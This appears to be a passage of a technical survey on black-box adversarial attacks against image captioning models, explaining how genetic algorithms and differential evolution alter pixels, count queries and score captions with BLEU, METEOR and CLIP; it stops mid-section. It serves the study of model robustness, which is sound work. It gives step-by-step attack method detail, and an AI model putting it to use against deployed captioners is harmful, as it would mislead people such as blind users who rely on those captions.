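# Black-box adversarial attacks on image captioning models using evolutionary search

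## Captioning models, adversarial images and evolutionary search

An image captioning model (a captioner, for short) produces a sentence that describes a picture. Captioners help blind people use the web and let anyone search a photo collection in ordinary language. Like other neural networks, a captioner can fail badly on a picture that looks normal to a person if someone has altered the pixels in the right way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that it still looked like a stop sign, but the captioner described a brown teddy bear lying on a bed.

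An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate how to change each pixel to produce such an alteration. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's output, and so has to search by trial and error. Evolutionary algorithms are one way to do this. They keep a set of altered images, submit each one to the model, and build new images from those that worked best.

### From pixels to a sentence

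A colour image reaches the captioner as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image encoder turns this grid into a list of vectors, most of them a summary of some part of the picture. A decoder, which is a language model, then writes the caption one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The probability of a whole caption is therefore a product:

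p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × p(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

The decoder stops when it produces an end symbol. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models that combine vision and language, describes nearly all of these models as repeating three operations: encoding, reasoning over the encoded vectors, and decoding.

If the decoder always picks the most likely word, the same image always gets the same caption. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, the same image can get different captions, which adds noise when an attacker compares images by their captions.

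The attacks in this field concentrate on a handful of models. The oldest still regularly attacked is *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), which pairs a convolutional network, which builds up features by sliding small filters across the image, with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one word to the next. An earlier captioner, Show-and-Tell, gave its recurrent network the image once, at the start. *Show, Attend and Tell* keeps a separate feature vector aᵢ for each region of the image, and its recurrent network, the decoder, recalculates the regions' weights before each word. In the "soft" version, the weights αₜᵢ for word t add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum Σᵢ αₜᵢaᵢ. The weights also give a map of which regions contributed to which word, and attackers have used such maps to choose which pixels to alter.

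ViT-GPT2 uses transformers for both its encoder and its decoder. The encoder, a vision transformer, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. The decoder is the text generator GPT-2. In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) chose to attack ViT-GPT2 because it was the most used image-to-text model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models.

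*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), from Salesforce Research, also starts with a vision transformer and adds layers to the text decoder that let each new word draw on the patch vectors. It is fine-tuned on images of 384 by 384 pixels, which divide into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder adds one more vector for the whole image.

More recent work attacks unified vision-language models, which use one network for captioning and other visual tasks. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) attack three of these models (Florence-2, OFA and UnifiedIO-2) and test whether one altered image disrupts the caption, the object detection and the object's location at the same time.

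Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* that captioners frequently rely on off-the-shelf visual models. This applies to all the families above, and an attacker who correctly guesses which model a captioner uses as its encoder can download that part of the system.

### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is the change an attacker adds to a clean image to make the model err. If x is the clean image and Δx the perturbation, the captioner receives x′ = x + Δx. The perturbation has to be small, because a large one would amount to replacing the image. Researchers measure its size in several ways.

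One way to measure the size of a perturbation is to count the changed pixels. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) alters 500 pixels when attacking Show, Attend and Tell and 1,000 when attacking BLIP. Another measure is the maximum change to any single pixel value, called the L∞ norm, which *AICAttack* also limits, to 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean change per pixel, averaging the absolute change over every pixel in every colour channel. Chen and colleagues use the L2 distance, which squares each change, so large changes count disproportionately.

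These measures can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and, with three channels, 150,528 values. If one attacker changes 500 pixels by 50 in all three channels and another changes every value in the image by 25, the first perturbation is larger by maximum change (50 against 25) but smaller by mean change (about 0.5 against 25). A claim that one attack is stealthier than another is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which measure was used.

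The notation makes this worse because authors often write the size limit as epsilon (ε) but use the same symbol for different quantities, some of which are not sizes.

| Work | What ε stands for | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Lapid and Sipper | maximum change to a pixel value | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | maximum change to a pixel value | a preset budget |
| Zeng and colleagues | mean change per pixel | 15 and 25 in the main comparison |
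| Li and colleagues (AICAttack) | step size of a rival gradient attack; limits on maximum change and L2 distance for a rival swarm search | 8; 16 and 5.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | margin by which the wanted word must outscore its nearest competitor | 1 in most experiments |
| Aafaq and colleagues | factor that scales the perturbation before it joins the image | fixed in advance |

Two authors may define ε the same way but scale pixel values differently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 is a change of about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

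### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the captioner. Most of this literature follows the scheme set out by Zeng and colleagues. A white-box attacker has access to the architecture, the weights, the gradients and the probability of each word. A grey-box attacker has access to part of this, usually the image encoder. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read outputs. A black-box attack is score-based if those outputs include word probabilities, and decision-based if they consist of the caption text alone. The decision-based case is the hardest and probably the closest to a public captioning service.

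The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" are not always reliable. Zeng and colleagues reclassify one earlier attack, originally described as black-box, as grey-box because it uses the victim's own image encoder as a stand-in. AICAttack raises a similar question because, although it needs no gradients from the victim, it chooses pixels using attention scores from a captioning network such as Show, Attend and Tell, which is also one of its two victims. These scores come from outside the victim when the attack targets BLIP, but when it targets Show, Attend and Tell, they seem closer to internal information about the victim.

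Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong caption. A targeted attack must make the captioner produce a caption the attacker chose beforehand, or at least one with the same meaning. Chen and colleagues add an intermediate case, where the caption must contain certain keywords but the model can build any sentence around them. Success is harder to define in all three cases than for an attack on an image classifier, which outputs one label from a fixed list. For example, "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" and "A stop sign on the corner of a street" are different strings, but changing one to the other would not count as a successful attack.

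The first attacks on captioning models were white-box. Chen and colleagues released Show-and-Fool in December 2017. It uses gradients to minimise c·loss(x + Δx) + ‖Δx‖², where the loss falls as the caption approaches the chosen one, the squared L2 term keeps the perturbation small, and the constant c balances the two. They describe it as the first work of its kind, but Aafaq and colleagues credit Xiaojun Xu and co-authors with an earlier attack, which treated a whole caption as a single label. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) objected that Show-and-Fool drops a normalising term from the word probabilities as if it were constant, although it depends on the perturbation. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) rated attacks on captioning as less popular than attacks on other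 mainstream vision tasks. Aafaq and colleagues moved to grey-box access in 2021, as did Lapid and Sipper two years later, and the black-box evolutionary attacks of Zeng and colleagues and of AICAttack followed in 2024. White-box work has continued, and *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) controls BLIP's captions by altering 7 of its 577 patches.

All the white-box attacks rely on the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value that gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. To compute it, the attacker works backwards through every layer of the network, which requires the weights. A captioning service returns a sentence but not the weights, so an outsider cannot compute the gradient.

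An attacker with score-based access can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, resubmitting the image and recording how the probabilities change. For a 224-by-224 image, estimating a single gradient this way takes 150,528 submissions, plus one for the unaltered image, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Changing many values at once in random directions takes fewer submissions but gives a rougher estimate. The method mostly fails with decision-based access because text changes in jumps. A tiny change to one pixel will nearly always leave the caption unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero and the attacker does not learn how to change the image.

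### The evolutionary loop and its cost

Evolutionary algorithms get around this because they only ever compare. They need to know which of two altered images did better, and the size of the step between the images does not have to be small. Lin and colleagues note that such methods suit discrete and non-differentiable problems for this reason. (Their own attack is not black-box, however. It runs an evolutionary search on the outside and still takes gradient steps for each candidate image.)

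The details vary from one algorithm to another, but the loop has five steps.

1. **Initialise.** The attacker makes a number of copies of the clean image and gives each its own random perturbation. Each altered copy is an individual, and the number of copies is the population size, NP. Zeng and colleagues, for example, begin by adding to each pixel value a random amount within a set range, and they narrow that range where an attention map rates a pixel as unimportant.
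2. **Query.** The attacker submits each individual to the captioner and records the caption. One submission is one query.
3. **Score.** A formula turns each caption into a number, its fitness. In an untargeted attack this might be the overlap with the correct caption, and in a targeted attack the distance from the wanted one; in both of these lower is better.
4. **Breed.** The attacker builds new images from the existing ones. A genetic algorithm mixes the pixel values of two parents and adds random changes, while differential evolution shifts one individual by a scaled difference between two others.
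5. **Select.** Once the new images have captions and scores of their own, the better images stay and the worse ones go. In the attack of Zeng and colleagues each offspring competes with its own parent and takes its place if its fitness is at least as good.

Steps 1 to 3 set up the starting population. Each later round, called a generation, consists of breeding, querying the model with the offspring, scoring them and selecting.

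The cost follows from counting the queries. The starting population takes NP of them. If each individual produces one offspring per generation, every generation takes another NP, and the parents cost nothing extra because the attacker has kept their scores. For a run of G generations:

queries = NP + NP × G = NP × (G + 1)

With 40 individuals and 50 generations, attacking one image takes 40 × 51 = 2,040 queries: 40 to score the starting population and 2,000 for the offspring. The formula assumes that the attacker runs all the generations, even after a success, and that the captioner always gives the same caption for the same image. If the captions are random and the attacker re-tests the parents for a fair comparison, each generation takes 2 × NP queries. Some attacks contain more than one search. Zeng and colleagues first run an evolutionary search to collect words that the captioner can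 produce from images close to the clean one, then run a further search for the attack itself, so the total number of queries is the sum of both.

The same 2,040 queries would also cover 20 individuals over 101 generations, or 204 individuals over nine. The three plans cost the same on a service that charges per image, but they take different amounts of time. An attacker can submit a whole generation at once but has to wait for its scores before breeding the next, which means ten rounds of waiting with 204 individuals and 102 with 20. The plans may also differ in how well they work. A small population may lose its variety early, leaving its members nearly identical and stuck near a poor solution, which is known as premature convergence. A large population starts with more variety but has fewer generations to improve on it for the same money.

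An attacker has to decide how large a population justifies the extra queries. Zeng and colleagues chose 40 for their attack after comparing several sizes. The formula for the number of queries can't be used to tell whether 40 would also suit a different captioner or a tighter limit on the perturbation.

An attacker also needs to know when a search has converged, meaning that further generations no longer improve the best fitness. When offspring replace only parents that they match or beat, and the captioner is consistent, the best fitness never gets worse. A plot of it moves in steps and then flattens. A flat stretch may mean that the captioner now produces exactly the wanted caption. It may also mean premature convergence, stagnation (the population is still varied but has stopped producing anything better), or a pause before the next improvement. The attacker can recognize success from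 the best fitness value but can't use it to distinguish the other three cases, and each generation spent waiting uses another NP queries.

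## How genetic algorithms and differential evolution change an image

Genetic algorithms and differential evolution follow the same loop of querying, scoring and selecting, but they differ in how they create new images from old ones and which images they keep. Both work on lists of numbers, so an attacker must first choose which numbers represent an altered image.

### Turning an image into an individual

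The most direct choice is to encode every colour value in the image, as Zeng and colleagues do in their attack on captioning models. Their images have 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, so an individual is a list of 196,608 numbers. This dense encoding lets the search reach any perturbation, but each query returns only one caption for judging all 196,608 numbers.

A sparse encoding lists only the pixels that will change. The best-known example, from image classification, is *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which described a perturbation with five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of one pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. The work mostly used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the encoding greatly reduces the search by leaving only five numbers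 to find. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) extended the attack to five pixels, with each individual a five-by-five table.

AICAttack uses a sparse encoding to attack captioners. Li and colleagues store the position of each altered pixel and the change to its three colour values, a total of 2,500 numbers for Show, Attend and Tell and 5,000 for BLIP. They choose the pixels from the half of the image with the highest attention scores.

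Short lists make the search smaller but also complicate it. Pixel positions must be whole numbers, so the attacker has to round them after every calculation. The order of the list also affects the algorithm, though it doesn't change the picture. If two individuals alter the same five pixels but list them in different orders, an algorithm that mixes or subtracts them entry by entry will treat them as unrelated.

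Some encodings fall between these extremes. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) covers a picture with overlapping transparent shapes, each of which alters a whole patch of pixels. A circle takes seven numbers (two for the centre, one for the radius, three for the colour and one for the transparency), so 100 circles take 700. This attack, also on classifiers, keeps one parent and one child at a time, so it relies on random changes rather than mixing two solutions.

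### Keeping individuals within the limits

Each new image must have pixel values between 0 and 255 and a perturbation within the budget. Breeding adds and subtracts numbers without enforcing either limit, so the attacker has to repair the result before submitting it.

If the budget is a maximum change ε per value, the usual repair is clipping, which moves any number outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. For a clean value x, the range is

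max(0, x − ε) to min(255, x + ε)

With ε = 12, a pixel value of 250 in the clean image can become any value from 238 to 255, the maximum. Williams and Li clip pixel values to both the ε limit and the valid pixel range every time they turn a list of shapes into an image.

Clipping moves every value that overshoots a limit to the limit itself, so individuals become identical there. *JADE* (Zhang and Sanderson, 2009), which introduced an improved version of differential evolution, instead places an overshooting value halfway between the limit and the parent's value. With an upper limit of 72 and a parent at 62, the new value is 67. Zhang and Sanderson found that this works especially well when the best solution lies at or near a limit. The best adversarial images seem likely to lie there, since larger changes tend to damage the caption more.

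Zeng and colleagues limit the mean change, which clipping each value separately doesn't enforce, so they control it through the starting population. Each colour value has an attention weight A between 0 and 1, and its starting change is a random number between −Aη and +Aη, where η is ε divided by the average attention weight. A random number from that range has an average size of Aη/2, so the mean change in the starting perturbations is about ε/2, half the limit.

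The published algorithm for the captioner attack has no step that clips or rescales the later generations, and differential evolution can produce values outside its starting range. Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, the paper that introduced the method, describe a test where it found the correct answer well outside that range. Anyone reproducing the attack would need to add a check on the perturbation size.

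### A genetic algorithm step by step

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) applies a genetic algorithm to images, although it attacks classifiers rather than captioning models. The attacker sees the probability of every class and tries to make one particular wrong class the most probable. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and no value may change by more than a limit δ, which is 0.05 for photographs.

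The attack starts with six copies of the clean image (they chose six after comparing several sizes) and adds a random amount between −δ and +δ to every value. It then scores each copy:

fitness = log(probability of the target class) − log(total probability of all other classes)

A higher fitness is better. A target probability of 1% gives a fitness of −4.6, 20% gives −1.4 and 50% gives 0. Taking logarithms magnifies differences between small probabilities, so going from 0.1% to 1% raises the fitness by 2.3. This helps early in a search, when the target class is still very unlikely.

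The individual with the highest fitness passes unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism, so the best fitness never falls. The attack ends if the classifier already assigns this individual to the target class.

Otherwise the attack breeds five children to fill the remaining places. It chooses parents at random, with the fitter individuals more likely to be chosen. The probability of choosing individual i is

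exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Fₖ/τ)

where Fᵢ is its fitness and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours the best. Suppose that τ is 1 and the six individuals give the target class probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 10%. The last one then has a 52% chance of selection in each draw, and each of the first two has about 5%. The two parents of a child come from separate draws, so in this example both would be the best individual 27% of the time, and there would be nothing to mix.

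This is a fairly aggressive way to choose parents. The handbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* (Corne and Lones, 2018) describes two gentler methods that practitioners generally prefer. One uses only each individual's rank, and the other takes the best of three or four individuals picked at random. Both keep the search broader than methods that use fitness values directly, because an individual gets no extra advantage from the size of its lead.

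Crossover then builds the child one value at a time. Each value comes from parent 1 with probability p and from parent 2 otherwise. The paper gives the formula

p = fitness of parent 1 / (fitness of parent 1 + fitness of parent 2)

This formula is supposed to favour the fitter parent, but it does the reverse for most of the search because the fitness is negative whenever the target probability is below 50%. If parent 1 is at 1% and parent 2 at 20%, then p = −4.6 / (−4.6 − 1.4) = 0.77, and the child takes 77% of its values from the worse parent. Alzantot and colleagues also describe p in terms of selection probabilities, and they probably intended the formula to use those, which would give the better parent 96% (with τ = 1). If an attacker implements the formula as printed, crossover will work against selection.

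Next, mutation gives each value in the child a probability ρ of receiving a random change between −αδ and +αδ. In the CIFAR-10 experiments ρ is 5% and α is 1, so about 154 of the 3,072 values change in each child. Corne and Lones give 4% to 8% as the typical range for genetic algorithms. The attack then clips the child to within δ of the clean image. The five children and the best individual form the next generation. The attack discards the other five members of the old generation, even if they were better than the children that replace them.

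Alzantot and colleagues made two additions for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. The first adjusts the mutation settings during the run:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ)

The counter k goes up by one whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations. At the start, half of the values change by up to 40% of the limit. After 16 such plateaus, both the share of values that change and the maximum change reach their minimum, so a tenth of the values change by up to 15% of the limit. The reasoning is that large mutations make fast progress early on but later keep overshooting.

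Williams and Li instead increase mutation when the search stalls. The longer their search goes without an improvement, the more likely it is to replace some of a shape's numbers with new random ones, and this probability returns to zero after an improvement. Reducing mutation makes sense if the search is close to a good solution and needs finer steps, while increasing it makes sense if the search is stuck near a poor one.

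The other addition reduces the number of values to search. The attack evolves a small noise image, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph and adds it, so each evolved number affects a group of neighbouring pixels. The classifier, Inception-v3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. Alzantot and colleagues set the reduced size to 96. If this means a noise image of 96 by 96 pixels, the attack searches 27,648 values, about a tenth as many.

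Together, the two additions cut the median number of queries for a successful attack on Inception-v3 from 97,493 to 11,081, and the attack succeeded on all 100 test images with or without them. In a separate comparison, adaptive mutation needed fewer queries than fixed mutation rates, but it isn't clear how much each addition contributed to the ninefold reduction.

### Adapting the genetic algorithm to a captioner

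An attack on a captioner calculates fitness from the caption, for example by measuring its similarity to the sentence the attacker wants. The attack also needs a different stopping rule, such as an exact match or a minimum similarity.

The new fitness affects how the attack chooses parents. GenAttack's fitness can easily differ by 3 or 4 between individuals, but a text similarity usually lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, an individual with a similarity of 0.95 would be only 1.35 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.65, so selection would have little effect. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the ratio to about 20. If the score is a distance, where lower is better, the attacker has to reverse its sign, or selection will favor the worst images.

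Ties in fitness are a harder problem. A classifier's probabilities move slightly with almost any change to the image, so one of six individuals nearly always has the highest fitness. With decision-based access to a captioner, all six may produce the original caption and have the same fitness. The choice of parents is then random, and the population changes without direction until one member happens to produce a different caption. GenAttack's adaptive schedule could make this worse by shrinking the mutations while fitness is not improving, when only a larger change might alter the caption. This suggests that six individuals may be too few for a captioner, although this is reasoning from how the algorithm works and not an experimental result.

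### Differential evolution

Storn and Price designed differential evolution (DE) for problems that have continuous variables and may have no usable gradient. DE takes its steps from the differences between individuals already in the population, whereas a genetic algorithm such as GenAttack draws its mutations from a range the attacker has chosen.

In each generation every individual xⱼ serves once as a parent. To produce its child, the attacker picks three other individuals at random and combines them into a mutant:

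v = x_r1 + F(x_r2 − x_r3)

The three population members must differ from one another and from the parent, so the population needs at least four members. The scale factor F is usually between 0 and 1, although Storn and Price allow values up to 2. Zeng and colleagues use 0.7, and Li and colleagues use 0.5.

Crossover then mixes the mutant with the parent to give a trial individual u. For each coordinate i, the attacker draws a random number between 0 and 1:

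uᵢ = vᵢ if the random number is at most CR; otherwise uᵢ = xⱼᵢ

The original method always takes one randomly chosen coordinate from the mutant, so that the trial isn't simply a copy of the parent. Zeng and colleagues leave this rule out. The omission makes no practical difference because, with 196,608 coordinates and a crossover rate of 0.7, about 138,000 values in each trial come from the mutant anyway.

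In the last step of DE, the trial competes with its own parent, and the better one stays in the population. A strong individual can therefore hold only its own place, whereas in GenAttack it can become the parent of most of the next generation. A weak individual survives until its own child beats it. Su and colleagues give this as a reason for using DE in their five-pixel attack. They argue that tournament selection can let the best individuals and their offspring take over within a few generations.

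Versions of DE differ in whether they keep the parent or the child when the two are equally good. Storn and Price keep the parent. The more recent description in *Unleashing the Potential of Differential Evolution through Individual-Level Strategy Diversity* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the child. This is a minor detail in most applications, but ties are common when the fitness comes from a caption. If equal children survive, an individual can drift across a region where every image gets the same caption, and may reach its edge. Otherwise, the individual stays where it is until a child is strictly better. Zeng and colleagues accept equal children, whereas Li and colleagues require a strictly lower BLEU score.

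The one-pixel attack uses a very simple form of DE. Su and colleagues start with 400 individuals, with pixel positions drawn uniformly at random and colours drawn from a normal distribution centred on 128, the middle of the scale. F is 0.5 and there is no crossover. In a targeted attack, the fitness is the classifier's probability for the target class. On CIFAR-10, the search stops once this exceeds 50% or after 100 generations, so it makes at most 400 × 101 = 40,400 queries. Success rates for untargeted attacks on three classifiers ranged from 22.6% to 35.2% on the original CIFAR-10 test images, and from 63.5% to 72.9% on a version of the test set that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images.

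Both papers on these few-pixel attacks give the mutation formula as x_r1 + F(x_r2 + x_r3). The second plus sign appears to be a misprint for a minus sign, since Su and colleagues describe the step in words as a difference. With the plus sign and F = 0.5, three colour values near 128 would give a mutant near 256, outside the range of valid colours.

The one-pixel attack can work without crossover because each individual is only five numbers long. A mutant is a weighted sum of three existing individuals, with weights 1, F and −F, which add up to 1. Without crossover or clipping, every later individual would also be a weighted sum of the starting ones. Four hundred starting individuals are more than enough for such sums to reach any combination of five numbers. But the 40 individuals that Zeng and colleagues use would confine the search to at most 39 independent directions out of 196,608. Crossover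 removes this limit because it chooses between the mutant and the parent separately for each value.

Other forms of crossover keep related numbers together. In exponential crossover, which Feng and colleagues describe alongside the standard binomial kind, the trial takes one unbroken run of coordinates from the mutant. If the list stores the image row by row, that run is a strip of neighbouring pixels. The five-pixel attack of Su and colleagues treats positions and colours as separate blocks, so a child can keep its parent's pixel positions but take new colours. The role of crossover in AICAttack is less clear, because Li and colleagues mention it in the text but their printed algorithm contains only mutation.

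### One step by hand

A one-pixel image, which has three values, is enough to illustrate the whole procedure. Suppose no value may change by more than 12, F is 0.5 and CR is 0.7.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 124 | 60 | 250 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 136 | 48 to 72 | 238 to 255 |
| x_r1 | 120 | 70 | 250 |
| x_r2 | 134 | 68 | 244 |
| x_r3 | 114 | 52 | 252 |
| Mutant | 130 | 78 | 246 |
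| Parent | 116 | 62 | 241 |
| Random number for crossover | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Trial before clipping | 130 | 78 | 241 |
| Trial after clipping | 130 | 72 | 241 |

The mutant's red value is 120 + 0.5(134 − 114) = 130, its green value is 70 + 0.5(68 − 52) = 78, and its blue value is 250 + 0.5(244 − 252) = 246. The random numbers for red and green are below 0.7, so the trial takes those two values from the mutant. The random number for blue is 0.92, so the trial keeps the parent's blue value of 241. The green value of 78 is above its upper limit of 72, so it is clipped to 72.

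The attacker submits the image with the pixel set to (130, 72, 241) and scores the caption. If fitness is a distance from the wanted caption, lower scores are better, so a trial that scores 0.29 replaces a parent that scored 0.36. If the trial scored 0.40, the parent would stay and the query would leave the population unchanged. The attacker then repeats these steps for each of the other individuals.

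### Moving towards the best image

The basic mutation takes no account of which individuals are doing well. It starts from a random individual and moves in a random direction, and only selection pushes the population towards better images. For their main attack, Zeng and colleagues use a form called current-to-best:

v = xⱼ + F(x_r1 − x_r2) + F(x_best − xⱼ)

The mutant starts from the parent, takes a random difference step as before, and also moves part of the way towards the best individual in the population. Rearranging the formula shows how strong this pull is:

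v = (1 − F)xⱼ + F·x_best + F(x_r1 − x_r2)

With F = 0.7, the mutant is 30% parent and 70% best individual, plus the random step. This speeds up the search because the best perturbation reaches the children of all the other individuals in the next generation. Under the basic formula, it would spread only when the random draws included it.

The same pull makes the individuals more alike. Suppose two parents have red values of 100 and 140 and the best individual has 130. Before the random step, their mutants have values of 121 and 133, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 12. This uses queries efficiently if the best individual is on the way to a good solution, but it leads to premature convergence if that individual is only the best of a poor population.

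Zeng and colleagues cite *JADE* for this formula and say it speeds up convergence and helps find the global optimum. But in that paper, Zhang and Sanderson consider such strategies fast but less reliable for this reason, particularly on problems with many local optima. Their proposal, current-to-pbest, replaces the single best individual with one picked at random from the top few. With 40 individuals and a setting of 10%, each mutant would move towards one of the best four, so the population would have several points to gather around.

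Researchers name DE's many variants in the form DE/x/y/z, where x is the starting point of the mutation, y is the number of differences and z is the type of crossover. The basic method is DE/rand/1/bin. DE/best/1 starts every mutant from the best individual, which makes it greedier still. DE/rand/2 adds a second random difference. *MetaDE* (2025) notes that strategies with two differences usually produce more varied offspring, but Storn and Price found that a second difference seemed to help diversity only if the population was large enough.

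A single population can also mix strategies. Feng and colleagues give each individual its own randomly chosen mutation formula, crossover type and settings at the start, and never change them, so greedy individuals search alongside exploratory ones. On standard numerical test problems and robot control tasks, this method matched or beat established versions of DE that adjust their settings during the run, and it worked especially well with large populations. Those tasks are quite different from attacking a captioner, where a large population requires many queries to the model.

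### Why the steps shrink

Early in a run the individuals differ widely, so DE takes large steps. In the worked example, red values of 134 and 114 gave a step of 10. If the population later gathers around a good solution, the same two individuals might have red values of 121 and 119, and the step would be 1 with the same F.

The steps also adjust separately for each value. If the caption depends heavily on one region of the image, selection removes individuals with unhelpful values there, and the steps in that region become small. Values that don't affect the caption can stay spread out, and their steps stay large. Corne and Lones report that the inventors of DE call this contour matching, meaning that the steps' size and direction come to fit the shape of the problem.

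In a genetic algorithm like GenAttack, the mutation range doesn't depend on how similar the individuals are. With the ImageNet settings, a mutation can initially change a pixel value by up to 5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. That limit can shrink but never falls below about 2, even if all six individuals are identical. At the minimum, mutation can't make very fine adjustments, but it can still produce new values.

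DE cannot change a pixel once every individual has the same value for it, because every difference there is zero and all the mutants have that value too. This is a problem only if the shared value is a bad one. Rounding makes it happen sooner when the captioner takes image files with whole-number colours, since a step of less than half a unit can be lost before the image is submitted.

Zeng and colleagues scale the starting noise by each pixel's attention weight, so a pixel with a weight of zero starts with its clean value in every individual. Neither the basic formula nor current-to-best can change that pixel, because both compute their steps from differences between individuals. A low weight makes the starting differences small, which leads to small steps. The attention map therefore affects the whole search, not just the first generation. This saves queries if the map is right about which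 pixels matter, but if it gives a weight of zero to a region that affects the caption, the attack can never use that region.

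## How a caption is turned into a fitness score

Evolutionary search selects images by a numerical fitness score. A classifier outputs a number directly, but an attacker with decision-based access to a captioner gets only a sentence. The attacker has to choose a formula that scores this sentence by comparing it with a correct caption or with the caption the attacker wants.

### Counting shared words

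The most common formula is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the new caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference caption. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a caption can't score well by repeating one correct word. BLEU-N combines the precisions for runs of one to N words:

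BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the new caption is at least as long as the reference. If the new caption is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the new caption.

Suppose the correct caption is "a cat runs on the grass" and the captioner produces "a dog runs on the grass" for an altered image. Five of the six words match, so p₁ is 5/6. Three of the five word pairs match ("runs on", "on the" and "the grass"), so p₂ is 3/5. The captions are the same length, so BLEU-2 is √(5/6 × 3/5), or about 0.71. BLEU-4, which also includes sequences of three and four words, is about 0.54.

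Three related scores appear in the attack literature, all of them higher for more similar captions:

- **METEOR**, from Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, also matches words with the same stem and synonyms, and lowers the score if the matching words are in a different order.
- **ROUGE**, from *ROUGE* (2004), was designed for summaries, and its most common version measures the share of the reference's n-grams that the new text contains.
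- **SPICE**, from Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, turns each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares the graphs.

AICAttack uses BLEU as its fitness score, and because the attack is untargeted, lower is better. The score is already below its maximum of 1 when the search starts. Li and colleagues report that Show, Attend and Tell scores 0.50 in BLEU-2 and 0.25 in BLEU-4 on unaltered photographs from COCO, a standard collection with five human captions per image.

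Banerjee and Lavie point out that BLEU multiplies the precisions for word runs of each length, so a single zero makes the whole score zero, and the score of one sentence can be meaningless. Any caption that shares no run of four words with the reference has a BLEU-4 of 0 unless the software smooths the counts. Once an individual reaches 0, a search that minimises BLEU-4 can't lower its score any further, even if the caption is still correct. The printed algorithm for AICAttack uses a BLEU function but doesn't specify the longest run of words to count, which makes a large difference to how easily a caption scores 0.

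### The two fitness functions of Ask, Attend, Attack

Zeng and colleagues use a different fitness in each of their two searches. The first search collects words related to a theme, such as "animal" or "photograph", and scores a caption by its overlap with that theme. If m words match (WordNet, a database of synonyms, decides what counts as a match), precision P is m divided by the length of the caption and recall R is m divided by the length of the theme. The fitness, where higher is better, is

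S_sem = (1 − γ(ch/m)^θ) × (α² + 1)PR / (α²P + R)

Here ch is the number of chunks, which are unbroken runs of matching words in the same order. The settings are α = 1, γ = 0.5 and θ = 3. Zeng and colleagues change METEOR's formula only by weighting recall and precision equally, whereas Banerjee and Lavie give recall nine times the weight of precision, which corresponds to α = 3.

For the cat and dog captions, P and R are both 5/6. The five matching words form two chunks ("a" and "runs on the grass"), so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/5)³ = 0.032 and the score is 0.81. The penalty is small even when reordering the words makes the sentence nonsensical. "The grass runs on a cat" contains all six words of the correct caption in three chunks and scores 0.94.

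A one-word theme gives the search very little information, because the fitness depends only on whether the word appears and how long the caption is. A caption with no match scores 0. With one match, the formula simplifies to 1/(t + 1), where t is the number of words in the caption, so a ten-word caption scores about 0.09.

The second search is the attack itself, and it compares meanings instead of words. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching pictures and sentences similar lists of numbers (embeddings). Zeng and colleagues feed the new caption u and the target caption v to the text encoder E and calculate

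S_clip = 1 − E(u)·E(v) / (‖E(u)‖ ‖E(v)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, or CLIP text similarity, and is 1 for identical captions. S_clip is therefore a distance, and lower is better. (The paper calls S_clip a similarity, but its results tables list the cosine itself, where higher is better.)

The captions of unaltered images already have an average similarity of 0.64 to the target for ViT-GPT2 and 0.646 for Show, Attend and Tell. The floor is thus about 0.64 and not 0, and the fitness starts near 0.36. To see how far an attack has really moved the caption, one can rescale the similarity s:

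progress = (s − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64)

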